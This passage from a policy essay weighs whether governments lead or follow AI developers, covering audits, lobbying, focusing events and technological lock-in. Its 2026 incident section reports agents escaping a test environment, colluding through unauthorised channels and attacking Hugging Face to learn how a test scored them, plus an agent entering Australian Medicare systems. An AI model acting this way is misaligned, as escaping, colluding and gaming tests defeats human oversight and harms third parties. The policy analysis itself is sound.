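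One appointment proves little about a whole government, but it shows that a state can recruit people who have worked at frontier developers. The US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also has researchers who can examine a frontier model's safeguards, as they did with Fable 5. Officials in 2018 had no comparable group of colleagues to consult.

Testers' findings depend on the access a company gives them. Brundage and colleagues report that details of how developers build, evaluate and protect their models remain largely hidden from outsiders. Most outside assessments rely on public information and products that anyone can use. When developers do give deeper access, they usually do so through individual contracts whose terms few people see. Developers can substantially influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and whether anyone publishes the result.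 Under those conditions, even a highly skilled tester may miss a danger in a model that the company uses only internally.

Brundage and colleagues use a scale of four levels of assurance to show how far AI auditing still has to go. At the lowest level, assessors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. This is the best that anyone currently does in AI. The next level requires more confidential information and an assessment of the whole company. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet technically or organisationally possible. This limit applies to both private and public assessors, so hiring more civil servants alone would not remove it.

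The Trump administration's voluntary review of models before release does not close the gap either. Chesterman points out that the benchmarking process is classified, so outsiders cannot check how good the government's tests are.

Governments have narrowed the expertise gap by hiring people who can test a model, but they often still need the developer's permission to look inside it. Legislatures now know enough to make access compulsory, so if they decline to, the reason will be political. Winter and Bullock put powers to gather information first among their recommendations because such powers would remove the need for permission.

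Brundage and colleagues propose independent private auditors with secure access to confidential information, because companies should not assess themselves and governments may lack the expertise, capacity and agility to do all the checking. They also want a body with government-approved standards to supervise the auditors and revoke the accreditation of bad ones, so the state would still have a role. Under this system, people outside the companies would understand their models even if governments never caught up.

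### Political money and economic dependence

Companies can also try to influence the politicians who would regulate them. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers the public rules meant to govern it. The largest AI spender in the 2026 US election campaign is Leading the Future, which favours rapid AI development and light regulation. It is a super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. Its donors include OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the AI company Perplexity, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026).

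Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the investment firm's founders, gave $25 million more in the spring. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026) links Silicon Valley's record sums to the industry's wish to fend off a growing patchwork of US state rules. WYSU (2026), a public radio station, reported that by June the group had raised more than $75 million and spent $23.5 million on dozens of races.

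The tracking site Citation Needed gives a slightly later spending total of $24.7 million across the group's three committees, with about $9.3 million spent supporting Republicans, $7.2 million supporting Democrats and $8 million opposing Democrats. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that the main committee still had $31.5 million at the end of June, after transferring $20 million to its two affiliates. These figures, from official filings, are well below the $125 million that Leading the Future said in February it had raised. Unpaid pledges might explain the difference.

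These sums are large for a campaign about one industry, but the $75 million is less than 0.03% of what private investors put into US AI companies in 2025. The donors could therefore spend many times more if they thought it worked.

It is unclear whether this spending works. In July Axios reported that candidates were not yet clearly winning or losing on AI alone. The industry is also divided. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit organisation that advocates for AI safety and has ties to three super PACs. A legislator who votes for regulation may therefore lose one group of AI donors and gain another, though the group opposed to regulation has more money. The spending may prevent governments from mattering, but it is also evidence that they could matter, because companies would have no reason to spend tens of millions of dollars against rules in US states if they expected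 those rules to be harmless.

Capture can look like support for regulation. Chesterman observes that technology companies increasingly accept regulation in theory while opposing specific proposals. He wrote in an earlier Just Security essay, *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, when the EU's AI Act was still a draft, that the largest companies call for regulation partly because they hope friendly rules will protect their position and raise their competitors' costs. A parliament could then pass a law that looks ambitious but mainly suits the companies already in the lead.

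Economic dependence may influence governments more than lobbying does. If pensions, share prices and growth all rest on AI investment, a finance minister will hesitate to do anything that might frighten investors, even if no company lobbies. Chesterman argues that AI companies have made vast parts of the economy dependent on their success. Scholars of international relations have expected something like this since the 1970s. Leung's thesis surveys their predictions that governments would compete to attract multinational companies by lowering taxes and standards until they had little independent policy left. Other scholars in the same debate replied that the state's role had changed but not shrunk.

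This argument is hard to test because it predicts what governments will not do, such as introduce a bill. It also assumes that officials see regulation as a greater threat to investment than an AI failure. If a large share of the economy depends on AI, a serious failure could do enormous economic damage, so a finance minister might support safety rules. China has shown that a government can confront its companies despite large losses. Chesterman recounts in his Just Security essay that China broke up technology firms between 2020 and 2023, splitting Alibaba into six parts, in a campaign that wiped trillions of dollars off share values. He doubts that Washington or Brussels would accept such losses.

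### The fear of losing to China

American officials who worry about regulating AI too strictly are often thinking of China. They argue that if US rules slow US companies, Chinese companies will take the lead and the world will be no safer. Governments elsewhere also fear that developers will move. In his earlier essay, Chesterman noted that no major jurisdiction had banned work on general AI, even though some researchers were warning of a threat to human existence. He suggested that the danger did not seem immediate or that governments expected a ban to push the research elsewhere. Even Winter and Bullock, who want governments to prepare, accept that overly restrictive rules could send development to places with less oversight.

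A threat to leave a country is weaker from a frontier AI developer than from most software companies. Chesterman stresses that computing power, cloud services and model development are concentrated in a few firms in a few jurisdictions. A developer that left the United States would need to find enough advanced chips and electricity elsewhere, and US export controls cover many of those chips. Smaller countries have less leverage, and he thinks it is rational for them to adopt rules made by others.

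Rivalry with China also gives a government reasons to control its companies. In 2018 the Trump administration invited technology firms to the White House and praised its own "free market approach" to AI. That year Congress also strengthened the screening of foreign investment, after a Defense Department report warned that Chinese buyers were avoiding the existing checks. The Commerce Department began to consider export controls on a list of emerging technologies, and AI had the longest section. Leung's thesis treats such measures as typical of a state that has come to see the spread of a technology as a danger.

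Fear of China therefore makes a government reluctant to impose safety duties that might slow its own developers, but eager to impose security controls that keep their work from a rival. Chesterman's earlier essay describes the United States as acting decisively only when it sees an AI arms race. On this evidence, the follower view is more convincing about consumer protection and ordinary safety testing than about exports, investment and military use.

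### Where the decisions are made

Unlike the previous four arguments, the one in Chesterman's 2026 essay doesn't depend on governments being weak, captured or afraid. He accepts that states keep formidable powers to regulate markets, restrict strategic inputs such as chips, and impose heavy costs on companies. But a few private firms make the most important decisions about frontier AI: what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it. In his account, the difficulty is that public authority no longer matches where people exercise this kind of power.

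He illustrates the mismatch with the Global Digital Compact, which UN member states adopted in 2024. In it, they committed to making their laws on digital technology comply with international law, including human rights law, but only "call[ed] on" technology companies to respect human rights. The example is a little unfair, because international agreements ordinarily bind states and leave each state to bind its own companies. Still, it shows how far removed an agreement among governments can be from the people who decide what a model will do.

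Chesterman also thinks state power over AI depends a great deal on who holds office. The Trump administration abandoned its predecessor's rule on exporting model weights before the rule had much effect, but kept and adapted the controls on advanced chips.

The strength of Chesterman's argument depends on how many of his four decisions companies would make differently because of what a government might do. The June 2026 directive affected the release of Fable 5 and also its safeguards, since Anthropic added a stricter filter. It had no visible effect on what Anthropic chose to build or how fast. A government that can only delay or block a finished product has real power, but it acts after the company has made the most important decisions about the technology's direction.

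### A disagreement partly about timing

Leung's propositions concern the formative stage of AI governance, when companies know most and few rules exist. Garfinkel was thinking about a later point, when failures have done serious damage or seem likely to. Both could be right, because companies might write the early standards while governments watch, and governments might then take control after a disaster. Leung's thesis describes roughly that sequence, and when she wrote it, she placed AI in the commercial phase that comes before the main conflict with the state.

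They conflict over whether the early period limits what governments can do afterwards. Leung hoped that companies would set an example and that others would follow it. If that happens, officials who step in during a crisis may find that companies designed the available tests, trained most of the experts and wrote the standards that everyone uses. The officials would have authority but few options. Collingridge's dilemma also suggests that waiting limits governments, because the damage that persuades them to act tends to appear after control has become difficult.

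Garfinkel would have to reply that a crisis changes what people will accept. Shutting down a widely used product seems unthinkable in an ordinary year but may seem obviously right in the week after a catastrophe. Chesterman agrees that crises matter, at least internationally. He argues that major change in global institutions requires one, and notes that states created the International Atomic Energy Agency after the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. But a crisis can motivate a government without making it competent. A government that has spent ten years following may act forcefully and badly when a crisis comes, which Winter and Bullock want to prevent by building capacity early.

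### What would count as evidence

If the follower view is right, we should expect new laws to require mostly what leading developers already do, and no developer to have to change much when a law takes effect. We should also expect governments to keep retreating from mandatory measures, whichever party is in power, and public testers to keep needing companies' permission. There is already some evidence of this. The rule on model weights did not survive a change of administration, and the pre-release scrutiny that the Trump administration arranged is voluntary. Chesterman adds that the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park led to AI safety institutes on several continents, but within two years governments had renamed the British and American institutes and turned the next major summit towards promoting AI.

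The view would be less convincing if a government made a frontier developer do something expensive that the developer had publicly opposed, and the developer was still doing it after an election. A US state law that passed despite heavy spending by Leading the Future would also count against the view, provided the law changed what companies did. The evidence would be stronger if public testers used compulsory access to find a danger that a company had missed or hidden, and then forced the company to fix it. Chip controls have survived under two administrations, which already counts against the view to some degree, although the controls concern who may buy hardware more than how developers behave.

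When a law copies company practice, the legislature may have followed the companies, or, on Leung's own account of incentives, the companies may have adopted the practice because they expected a law and wanted a mild one. To tell which happened, one would need to know whether the companies adopted the practice before or after officials began talking about requiring it, and whether they would drop it if the threat of a law went away.

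## Safety failures that do serious damage

If governments normally follow companies' lead on AI, a disaster is most likely to change that. Garfinkel's first premise is that national governments will not stay passive once AI safety failures become increasingly damaging or catastrophic failures become clearly plausible. People who think governments will mostly follow companies can agree that officials will react, but they expect the reaction to change companies' conduct very little.

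### How a disaster leads to a law

A focusing event is a sudden, visible harm that moves a problem up the political agenda. The political scientist Thomas Birkland defined the term more strictly in *After Disaster* (1997). The event must be sudden and fairly rare, and it must do harm or reveal that greater harm is possible. The harm must fall on a particular place or group. Policymakers and the public must also learn of the event at about the same time, which makes it hard for officials to settle the matter quietly.

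Birkland found that a disaster by itself does little to change policy. After US earthquakes, Congress discussed how to prevent future damage, because seismologists and engineers had organised and had proposals to offer. No comparable group existed for hurricanes, and after them members talked mostly about relief.

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) explains why it matters so much to have a proposal ready. It describes three largely independent processes. Officials come to see some condition as a problem. Specialists develop proposals, often years before any politician wants them. Elections and shifts in public mood change what politicians will support. When all three line up, a "policy window" opens, usually briefly. A disaster can make officials see a problem, but someone still has to develop a proposal and win the votes to pass it.

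Deborah Stone argued in 1989 that people demand government action when they can trace a harm to someone's choices, and tolerate the harm when it looks like bad luck. Together, these writers suggest that a failure leads to law when people can see the harm, know whom to hold responsible and already have a proposal. The theory is easy to abuse, since anyone can cite a law's passage as proof that a window was open. It is useful only if one can judge the conditions before knowing whether a law will pass.

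### Four earlier failures

Thalidomide, a sedative that a West German company began selling in 1957, caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children before the company withdrew it in late 1961. It harmed few Americans, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, had refused to approve it. The Washington Post told her story in July 1962, and President Kennedy signed a new drug law that October. Congress could move fast because Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959 and already had a bill. Britain set up a committee in 1963 to review new drugs that companies submitted voluntarily, and passed a binding statute in 1968. West Germany, where the drug did the most harm, did not pass a comprehensive law until 1976.

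A nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down on 28 March 1979. It released little radiation, and investigators found no detectable effects on anyone's health, but the accident showed how much harm a worse one could do. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which already had power over reactor licences, stopped issuing new operating licences for about a year and made plant owners improve training, control rooms and emergency plans. The industry also founded its own inspection body that December, since an accident at one company's plant could ruin every company.

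After the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008, Congress took less than three weeks to authorise $700 billion to rescue the financial system. Lasting rules came 22 months after the collapse, when President Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010. Among other things, the act created a consumer protection bureau that the law professor Elizabeth Warren had proposed in 2007. In 2018, Congress freed many mid-sized banks from the strictest supervision. One of them, Silicon Valley Bank, collapsed in 2023.

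Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, obtained data on Facebook users without their consent. Newspapers exposed it in March 2018, and Facebook later said that up to 87 million people might be affected. Mark Zuckerberg testified to Congress within a month, and in 2019 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, fined Facebook $5 billion for breaking an earlier settlement. But Congress passed no general privacy law. Although the culprits were obvious, few users could point to anything they had lost, and the two parties disagreed about whether a federal law should override state laws and whether it should let individuals sue. California passed its own privacy law in June 2018 because campaigners had a measure nearly ready for the ballot and legislators preferred to write the law themselves.

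These four cases cannot show how often a failure produces a law, because disasters that led to nothing are easier to forget. They do show that the amount of harm is a poor guide to the response. Three Mile Island caused no detectable injuries, but it changed the nuclear industry within a year because a regulator with strong powers already existed. After the Facebook scandal, a law passed in three months where a proposal was ready, but none passed where legislators were still arguing over the terms.

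### The warning about Mythos

The first large US government reaction of 2026 came before any disaster. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that appeared able to find security flaws in software used worldwide, and gave access only to a small group of trusted partners. O'Brien (2026) reports in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, the outgoing chair of the Federal Reserve, soon called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting about the risks.

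The White House then drafted an executive order on testing such models before release. President Trump cancelled the signing ceremony on 21 May, saying that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. On 2 June he signed a revised order, which lets developers give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. It also requires agencies to build a classified process for measuring how good models are at hacking.

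According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, the cancelled version had stricter requirements. David Sacks, by then an outside adviser to the president, secured a shorter testing period and a voluntary scheme, while others pushed for a mandatory one. He also helped get a clause stating that nothing in that part of the order authorises compulsory licensing of new models. It is uncertain how much Trump weakened the text because, according to O'Brien, people had described the cancelled version as voluntary too.

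JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* reports that Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman who co-chairs a bipartisan group on AI, complained that companies could still release powerful models without meaningful review. He also saw no clear guidance on what would happen if testers found a threat. Senator Mark Warner welcomed the order but said the administration was redoing something it had "hastily dismantled in its first year". Trump had repealed many of his predecessor's AI measures within hours of returning to office. A government that discards its preparations in a quiet period has to rebuild them in a hurry, with industry representatives taking part.

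The order supports the part of Garfinkel's premise about plausible danger, since officials acted because of what a model might make possible. It also gives some support to the follower view, because companies could decline to join the resulting scheme.

### The break-ins at Hugging Face and Medicare

In July, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from a test environment at OpenAI, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, later found that more than 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined the attack, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident*. The attack seems to have been aimed mainly at finding out how the test scored the agents. OpenAI called the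 incident a "warning shot", according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

Another OpenAI agent had already entered Australian government systems in June while collecting public health data. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent visited three government websites and opened some private files of general data about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI says the agent saw no patient records. The company did not notice the break-in until August, and told the government in September by emailing a public inbox. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had met OpenAI's chief executive a week before the government received formal notice.

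More incidents emerged in the autumn. Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had sent a false homicide report to the Philadelphia police, and the New York Times reported that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests.

These failures only partly fit Birkland's definition. They were new and alarming, and the Hugging Face attack suggested that worse was possible. But they did little lasting damage that the public could see, and Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the Medicare incident minor. Policymakers and the public learned of the Medicare break-in at the same time, as Birkland's definition requires, but about three months late. A company that controls when news of a failure comes out can weaken its political effect by delaying, even if it delays only because it didn't notice the failure.

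### What officials had done by December 2026

WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports that members of Congress introduced two bills in July and that others announced more in September. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, sent OpenAI a letter with 16 questions, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*.

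The FTC's investigation has more legal force. An official confirmed the investigation on 30 September, and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, first reported that the agency had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. Each subpoena was more than 50 pages long and covered safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). On 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The company warned investors that the investigation could be costly and could force it to change how it designs its models.

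On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Within days it told AI companies to report and fix any rogue behaviour by their products. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) calls this a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over them. It is doubtful how far the instruction binds the companies. Under its charter, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the task force is to examine whether companies should have a legal duty to report such incidents, which implies that they do not have a general one yet.

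US states turned to laws they already had. In November, California sued OpenAI for misleading consumers and creating a public nuisance, the first suit by a US state over the cyberattacks, according to Hindustan Times' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. Two days later, Arizona's attorney general announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI and other companies over agents that had apparently entered banks, according to 24 Chasa's *Аризона разследва OpenAI заради опасения от атаки на техни ботове срещу банки*.

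| Official response | Date in 2026 | Whether it bound anyone |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Act and AI Kill Switch Act, bills in the US House | 23 July | No; legislators were still debating regulation in mid-November |
| Senate subcommittee's probe of OpenAI | 9 September | No new duty; the letter asked for answers by 1 October |
| FTC investigation | Confirmed 30 September; demands on 14 and 26 October | Yes, to supply documents and testimony; no formal action announced by 4 November |
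| US task force's instruction to report incidents | By 13 October | Doubtful |
| European Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic | October | No new duty; formal investigations possible from December |
| Australian government's acceptance of a review's 18 recommendations | 10 November | Not yet; draft laws expected in early 2027 |
| California's lawsuit against OpenAI | 16 November | Not unless a court grants the order |
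| Arizona's criminal investigation | 18 November | No charges announced |

Australia has gone furthest towards new law. Parliament set up an inquiry into AI in August, before anyone in Canberra knew about the Medicare break-in. In October the inquiry's committee advised the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). In November Albanese promised mandatory safety standards and a regulator that could impose penalties. The review behind his announcement is more cautious in places. It advises the government to "consider" mandatory reporting, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), and officials will only study options for a criminal offence of failing to prevent such incidents.

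*Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026), by the law firm Piper Alderman, notes that none of the 46 recommendations in the committee's final report changes the law by itself. In late November Parliament did pass a binding law, described in ASPI's *Australia passes its Digital Duty of Care law* (2026), that makes online services, including AI chatbots, identify and reduce foreseeable harms. But it takes effect only in late 2027 and concerns services that people use, so it would probably not cover an agent escaping from a developer's private tests.

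The European Union already had the AI Act in place, and the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its annual sales for breaking it. The act exempts some research, but people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the break-ins might count as a failure to assess risks, according to Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*.

Kingdon's three processes help explain why Congress passed nothing in the months after the attack. The problem was on front pages and several proposals existed, but political conditions did not favor legislation. In September, Trump called the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax", the Speaker of the House said legislators could not rush, and the House was about to recess until after the midterm elections.

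### Damage and plausible danger

Garfinkel's predictions about actual damage and about plausible danger need separate tests, because governments face different demands in the two cases. After damage has occurred, officials can point to a victim and an event. To act on a danger, they have to persuade people that something will go wrong, and if they prevent it, nobody can prove they were right.

In 2026 the US federal government seemed to respond more strongly to the risk of damage than to damage itself, though one would expect the reverse. The only federal action that took a model off the market was the June directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which officials imposed because of what the models might let attackers do. After agents had broken into another company, the White House arranged a voluntary accord. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring,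 describes the June order as a reaction to cybersecurity risk and the September accord as a move in the opposite direction, towards what the president called "self-policing".

This is partly because the Commerce Department already claimed the power to stop exports by letter, while the agencies that deal with damage have to gather evidence and may have to prove a case in court. The kind of danger also mattered. Mythos raised the prospect of foreign spies and criminals attacking American banks, a familiar concern for national security officials. An agent that attacks a company to work out how a test is scored is not a threat that any department usually handles.

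This evidence doesn't show that governments will act on the danger Garfinkel had most in mind, a safety failure that ends or permanently cripples civilisation. Trump restricted models that could help human attackers but dismissed the idea that AI itself might destroy the world. Hawley's letter cited researchers' existential concerns, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI, but neither the letter nor the announcement could commit the government to act.

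### Too late, or aimed at the wrong thing

If the first serious AI failure were irreversible, the usual sequence of public shock, inquiry and legislation would never begin. Even for lesser failures, the time to react is shrinking, in some cases to less than any legislature needs to pass a law. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said that attackers once took about two and a half years to exploit a newly detected software flaw, and that AI had cut this to about ten hours.

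Garfinkel would answer that lesser failures will come first, and events in 2026 so far support him. In the Hugging Face incident, agents attacked a real company, coordinated without permission and sometimes disguised what they had done, but the results were not catastrophic. Such failures are useful as warnings only if someone notices them. METR reported that agents at OpenAI had been using unauthorised message boards since May, about two months before the attack. OpenAI also took about two months to discover the Medicare break-in. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* notes that companies have largely decided for themselves whether to disclose the incidents they discover.

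Governments can prepare for serious safety failures by creating powers before they need them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could respond to Three Mile Island at once because Congress had set it up years earlier. For AI, this would begin with compulsory reporting of near misses, which both OpenAI and Anthropic told Australia's parliament they would welcome. The Australian committee also wants evaluators to have employee-level access to developers' systems. To encourage honest reporting, it would stop regulators from using certain compulsory reports to penalise the companies that made them, though regulators could still investigate independently.

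Winter and Bullock doubt that developers' own incentives would be enough without such powers, because competition rewards speed and outsiders would bear much of the damage. But preparation does not fully answer the objection about irreversible failures. An inspector with good access might catch a dangerous system in time, but only if they know what to look for and someone has the power to stop the work that day.

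Governments may also react in time but address the wrong problem. The US law that followed thalidomide required proof that drugs worked, although thalidomide's problem was that it was unsafe. The law also tightened safety review, so Kefauver's earlier bill did some good on both efficacy and safety. In 2026 officials did not even agree about what had gone wrong. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said that logs of the incidents showed systems following instructions rather than acting on their own. METR described agents that worked together through a channel they were not allowed to use. Ordinary liability for careless companies may be enough if Ferguson is right, but if METR's description is more accurate, developers also need ways to control agents that work around their limits, which fines will not provide.

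Existing laws can also divert an investigation from the central problem. California has to argue that OpenAI deceived consumers or created a nuisance, because those are the claims it can bring. According to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major developer has found. The company has a point about the industry, but being one of several offenders is a weak defence. A court could still order OpenAI to test its models more safely on either ground. Legislators can also amend a poorly targeted law, as long as people could recover from the failure that prompted it.

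### Show and fatigue

Sceptics suspect that many of these responses are for show. Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026) calls the Senate investigation a mild concession to public opposition and notes that most bills on AI never reached a committee vote. When House members asked OpenAI for internal logs of the breach by 24 August, the company supplied some of them a week late. According to Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026), a bipartisan Senate group recommended in 2024 that the country spend at least $32 billion on AI and safeguards, but little followed. On the day of the September accord, Trump also issued a symbolic order telling federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

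The charge is fair for some of the responses but not all. The FTC can compel answers, and the law firm Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes growing enforcement pressure from some agencies alongside the administration's generally deregulatory approach. California says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a higher number than the company had disclosed publicly. People outside OpenAI would probably not have learned that figure if the state had only expressed concern instead of investigating.

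Attention may also fade, particularly if harm grows in small steps. This is a problem for Garfinkel's argument, because the gradual progress he expects may not produce focusing events, which draw attention by being sudden and rare. If each year's incidents are only a little worse than the last, people may get used to them, and further losses of control may not make the news. His premise is most likely to hold if AI happens to fail in a series of distinct shocks, each bad enough to frighten voters but small enough to recover from.

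Governments sometimes respond to diffuse harms without a single shocking event. In October a bipartisan group of eight US states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. Courts can consider such injuries case by case. A standing body also helps, because its staff keep working after the public loses interest, and the Australian committee recommended a permanent parliamentary committee on AI for a similar purpose. Attention grew in the months after the Hugging Face attack, partly because new incidents kept occurring. Even a law can lose its political support, as when the United States weakened bank supervision ten years after the financial crisis.

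### How far 2026 supports the premise

The year's events support Garfinkel's claim well if "not passive" means only that officials will do something. By the end of November, the FTC, members of both houses of Congress, two US states, the European Commission and the Australian government had all taken up failures of this kind. Even an administration hostile to AI regulation had a task force considering compulsory reporting. Clayton, who heads the task force, said of products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible" (quoted in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*).

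The premise challenges the follower view only if it means more than that, and the evidence for the stronger claim is thinner. By early December, none of the responses in the table had created a new legal duty on a developer to prevent such failures. The companies had changed their own conduct sooner. OpenAI published a framework for disclosing incidents in September, and both it and Anthropic had paused some testing and releases. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that the leaders of both companies were still calling for tighter guardrails on 30 November. A government declining to write rules that companies ask for does not fit the follower view well, though Ferguson suspects that some companies want regulation as a "moat" against competitors.

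It is too early to count this against Garfinkel. Five months is a short time, since Dodd-Frank took 22 months after a far larger disaster. The damage was also modest, so 2026 tested his claim about increasingly damaging failures only at the low end. Australia offers the next test, because its government has accepted specific recommendations and promised legislation. If a bill reached Parliament without compulsory reporting or penalties, that would suggest the reaction had faded. A harder test would come if an AI failure killed people or shut down a large bank. If Congress had still imposed no binding duty on developers two years later, that would be strong evidence against the premise, at least for the United States, where most frontier developers are based.

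## Institutions and design choices that are hard to undo

Garfinkel's second premise is that governments will take a large part in shaping whatever becomes locked in. Locked-in choices are much harder to revisit than a badly aimed safety law passed after a disaster, which legislators can usually amend later. Such choices can also become fixed without anything going wrong first.

### What lock-in means

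Lock-in here means that change has become very difficult or impossible, but writers on the far future use stricter definitions. *What is lock-in* lists several, including one that requires some property of the world to very probably hold for a very long time. Most AI decisions that governments face today could become locked in only in the weaker sense, for years or decades.

Lock-in differs from path dependence, in which an outcome depends on the order of earlier events. A ministry may keep its AI advisers in a particular building because a room was free when it hired the first one. That is path dependence but not lock-in, because the ministry could easily move them. Lock-in also differs from inertia, in which an arrangement survives because nobody has bothered to change it. Chesterman notes that maritime law long defined a ship as a "manned" vessel, which causes trouble for ships that steer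 themselves. Legislators can amend the definition, and few people would lose from the change.

Some acts, such as releasing a model's weights, are physically irreversible. But a release doesn't necessarily lock in an arrangement, because everyone may move to a better model within months. People could usually change a locked-in arrangement, but the money, effort or disruption involved deters them.

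### How a small early lead becomes permanent

Lock-in often develops through increasing returns, where a product becomes more valuable to each new user as more people adopt it. Engineers learn how to improve a popular design, suppliers make parts for it, and users can exchange files and advice. W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) showed that under these conditions, small early accidents can decide which of two technologies takes the whole market, and the winner may be the worse one.

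In an invented example, people choose one at a time between two designs for connecting AI agents to other software. Design A is worth 10 to an adopter, plus 1 for each person who has already adopted it. Design B is worth 8, plus 3 for each earlier adopter. The first person compares 10 with 8 and picks A. The second compares 11 with 8 and also picks A, and the gap grows by 1 with each adopter.

| Number of earlier adopters | Value of A if they all chose A | Value of B if they all chose B |
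|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 |
| 1 | 11 | 11 |
| 2 | 12 | 14 |
| 10 | 20 | 38 |

If everyone had chosen B, each person from the third onwards would have been better off. But nobody chooses B, because the first person to choose it would be worse off. A subsidy of just over 2 would lead the first person to choose B. The second would then get 10 from A or 11 from B, and would choose B without a subsidy.

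After ten people have adopted A, tipping the market to B costs much more. The eleventh person values A at 20 and B at 8, and so needs just over 12 to choose B. Each new adopter of B raises its value by 3, so the next three people need just over 9, 6 and 3, and the one after that needs only a token sum to break a tie. The total is just over 30, about fifteen times what it would have cost at the start. But to act at the start, a government would have to recognise B's potential before anyone had used it, as in Collingridge's dilemma.

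A company might also pay the subsidy. If one firm owned B, it could give the first adopter 2 and recover the money from later customers. AI companies that let people use their chatbots for free do something similar. Increasing returns therefore make early action valuable, but not necessarily by governments. A government has a special role when nobody owns the better design, or when the design benefits the public more than the people who buy it.

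### Who fixed earlier arrangements

Most of the world's nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, in which ordinary water both cools the core and slows down the neutrons. The economist Robin Cowan explained how this happened in *Nuclear Power Reactors: A Study in Technological Lock-in* (1990). In the early 1950s, engineers were working on several kinds of reactor, and nobody knew which would produce the cheapest electricity. The US Navy chose light water for submarines because it wanted a compact reactor quickly. The country's first full-scale civilian plant, opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957, used a design that grew out of the naval programme. Westinghouse and General Electric had learned the technology on Navy contracts and later sold light-water plants to utilities at a loss to win the market. American subsidies helped the design spread to Europe.

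Cowan thought that another type, such as the gas-cooled reactor, might have turned out cheaper if engineers had gained as much experience with it, though nobody can test this now. The Navy only wanted good submarines and had no plan to choose the world's power stations. As an early customer, then, a government can greatly influence which technology gets locked in without intending to.

US officials acted more deliberately over internet names. The domain name system turns names such as web addresses into the numbers that computers use. It works well only if everybody relies on the same master list, so a rival list with few users is almost worthless. Engineers designed the system in the 1980s with US government funding, and one of them, Jon Postel, managed much of it under a government contract. In January 1998 Postel asked the operators of eight of the internet's root servers, which hold the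 master list, to take their data from his computer instead of the official source. A White House adviser told him to reverse the change, and he did. Later that year the Commerce Department handed the work to ICANN, a new private non-profit organisation, which it supervised by contract until 2016. Engineers made the technical choices and a private body now runs the system, but US officials chose that body.

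Governments had almost nothing to do with the QWERTY keyboard. Remington began selling typewriters with roughly this layout in the 1870s. The economic historian Paul David argued in 1985 that it survived, despite a better layout patented by August Dvorak in 1936, because typists had learned QWERTY and employers bought machines to suit them. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found that the US Navy trial behind much of the Dvorak layout's reputation was badly designed, and that Dvorak may have been involved in it. A more careful government test in 1956 found no advantage in retraining typists to use his layout.

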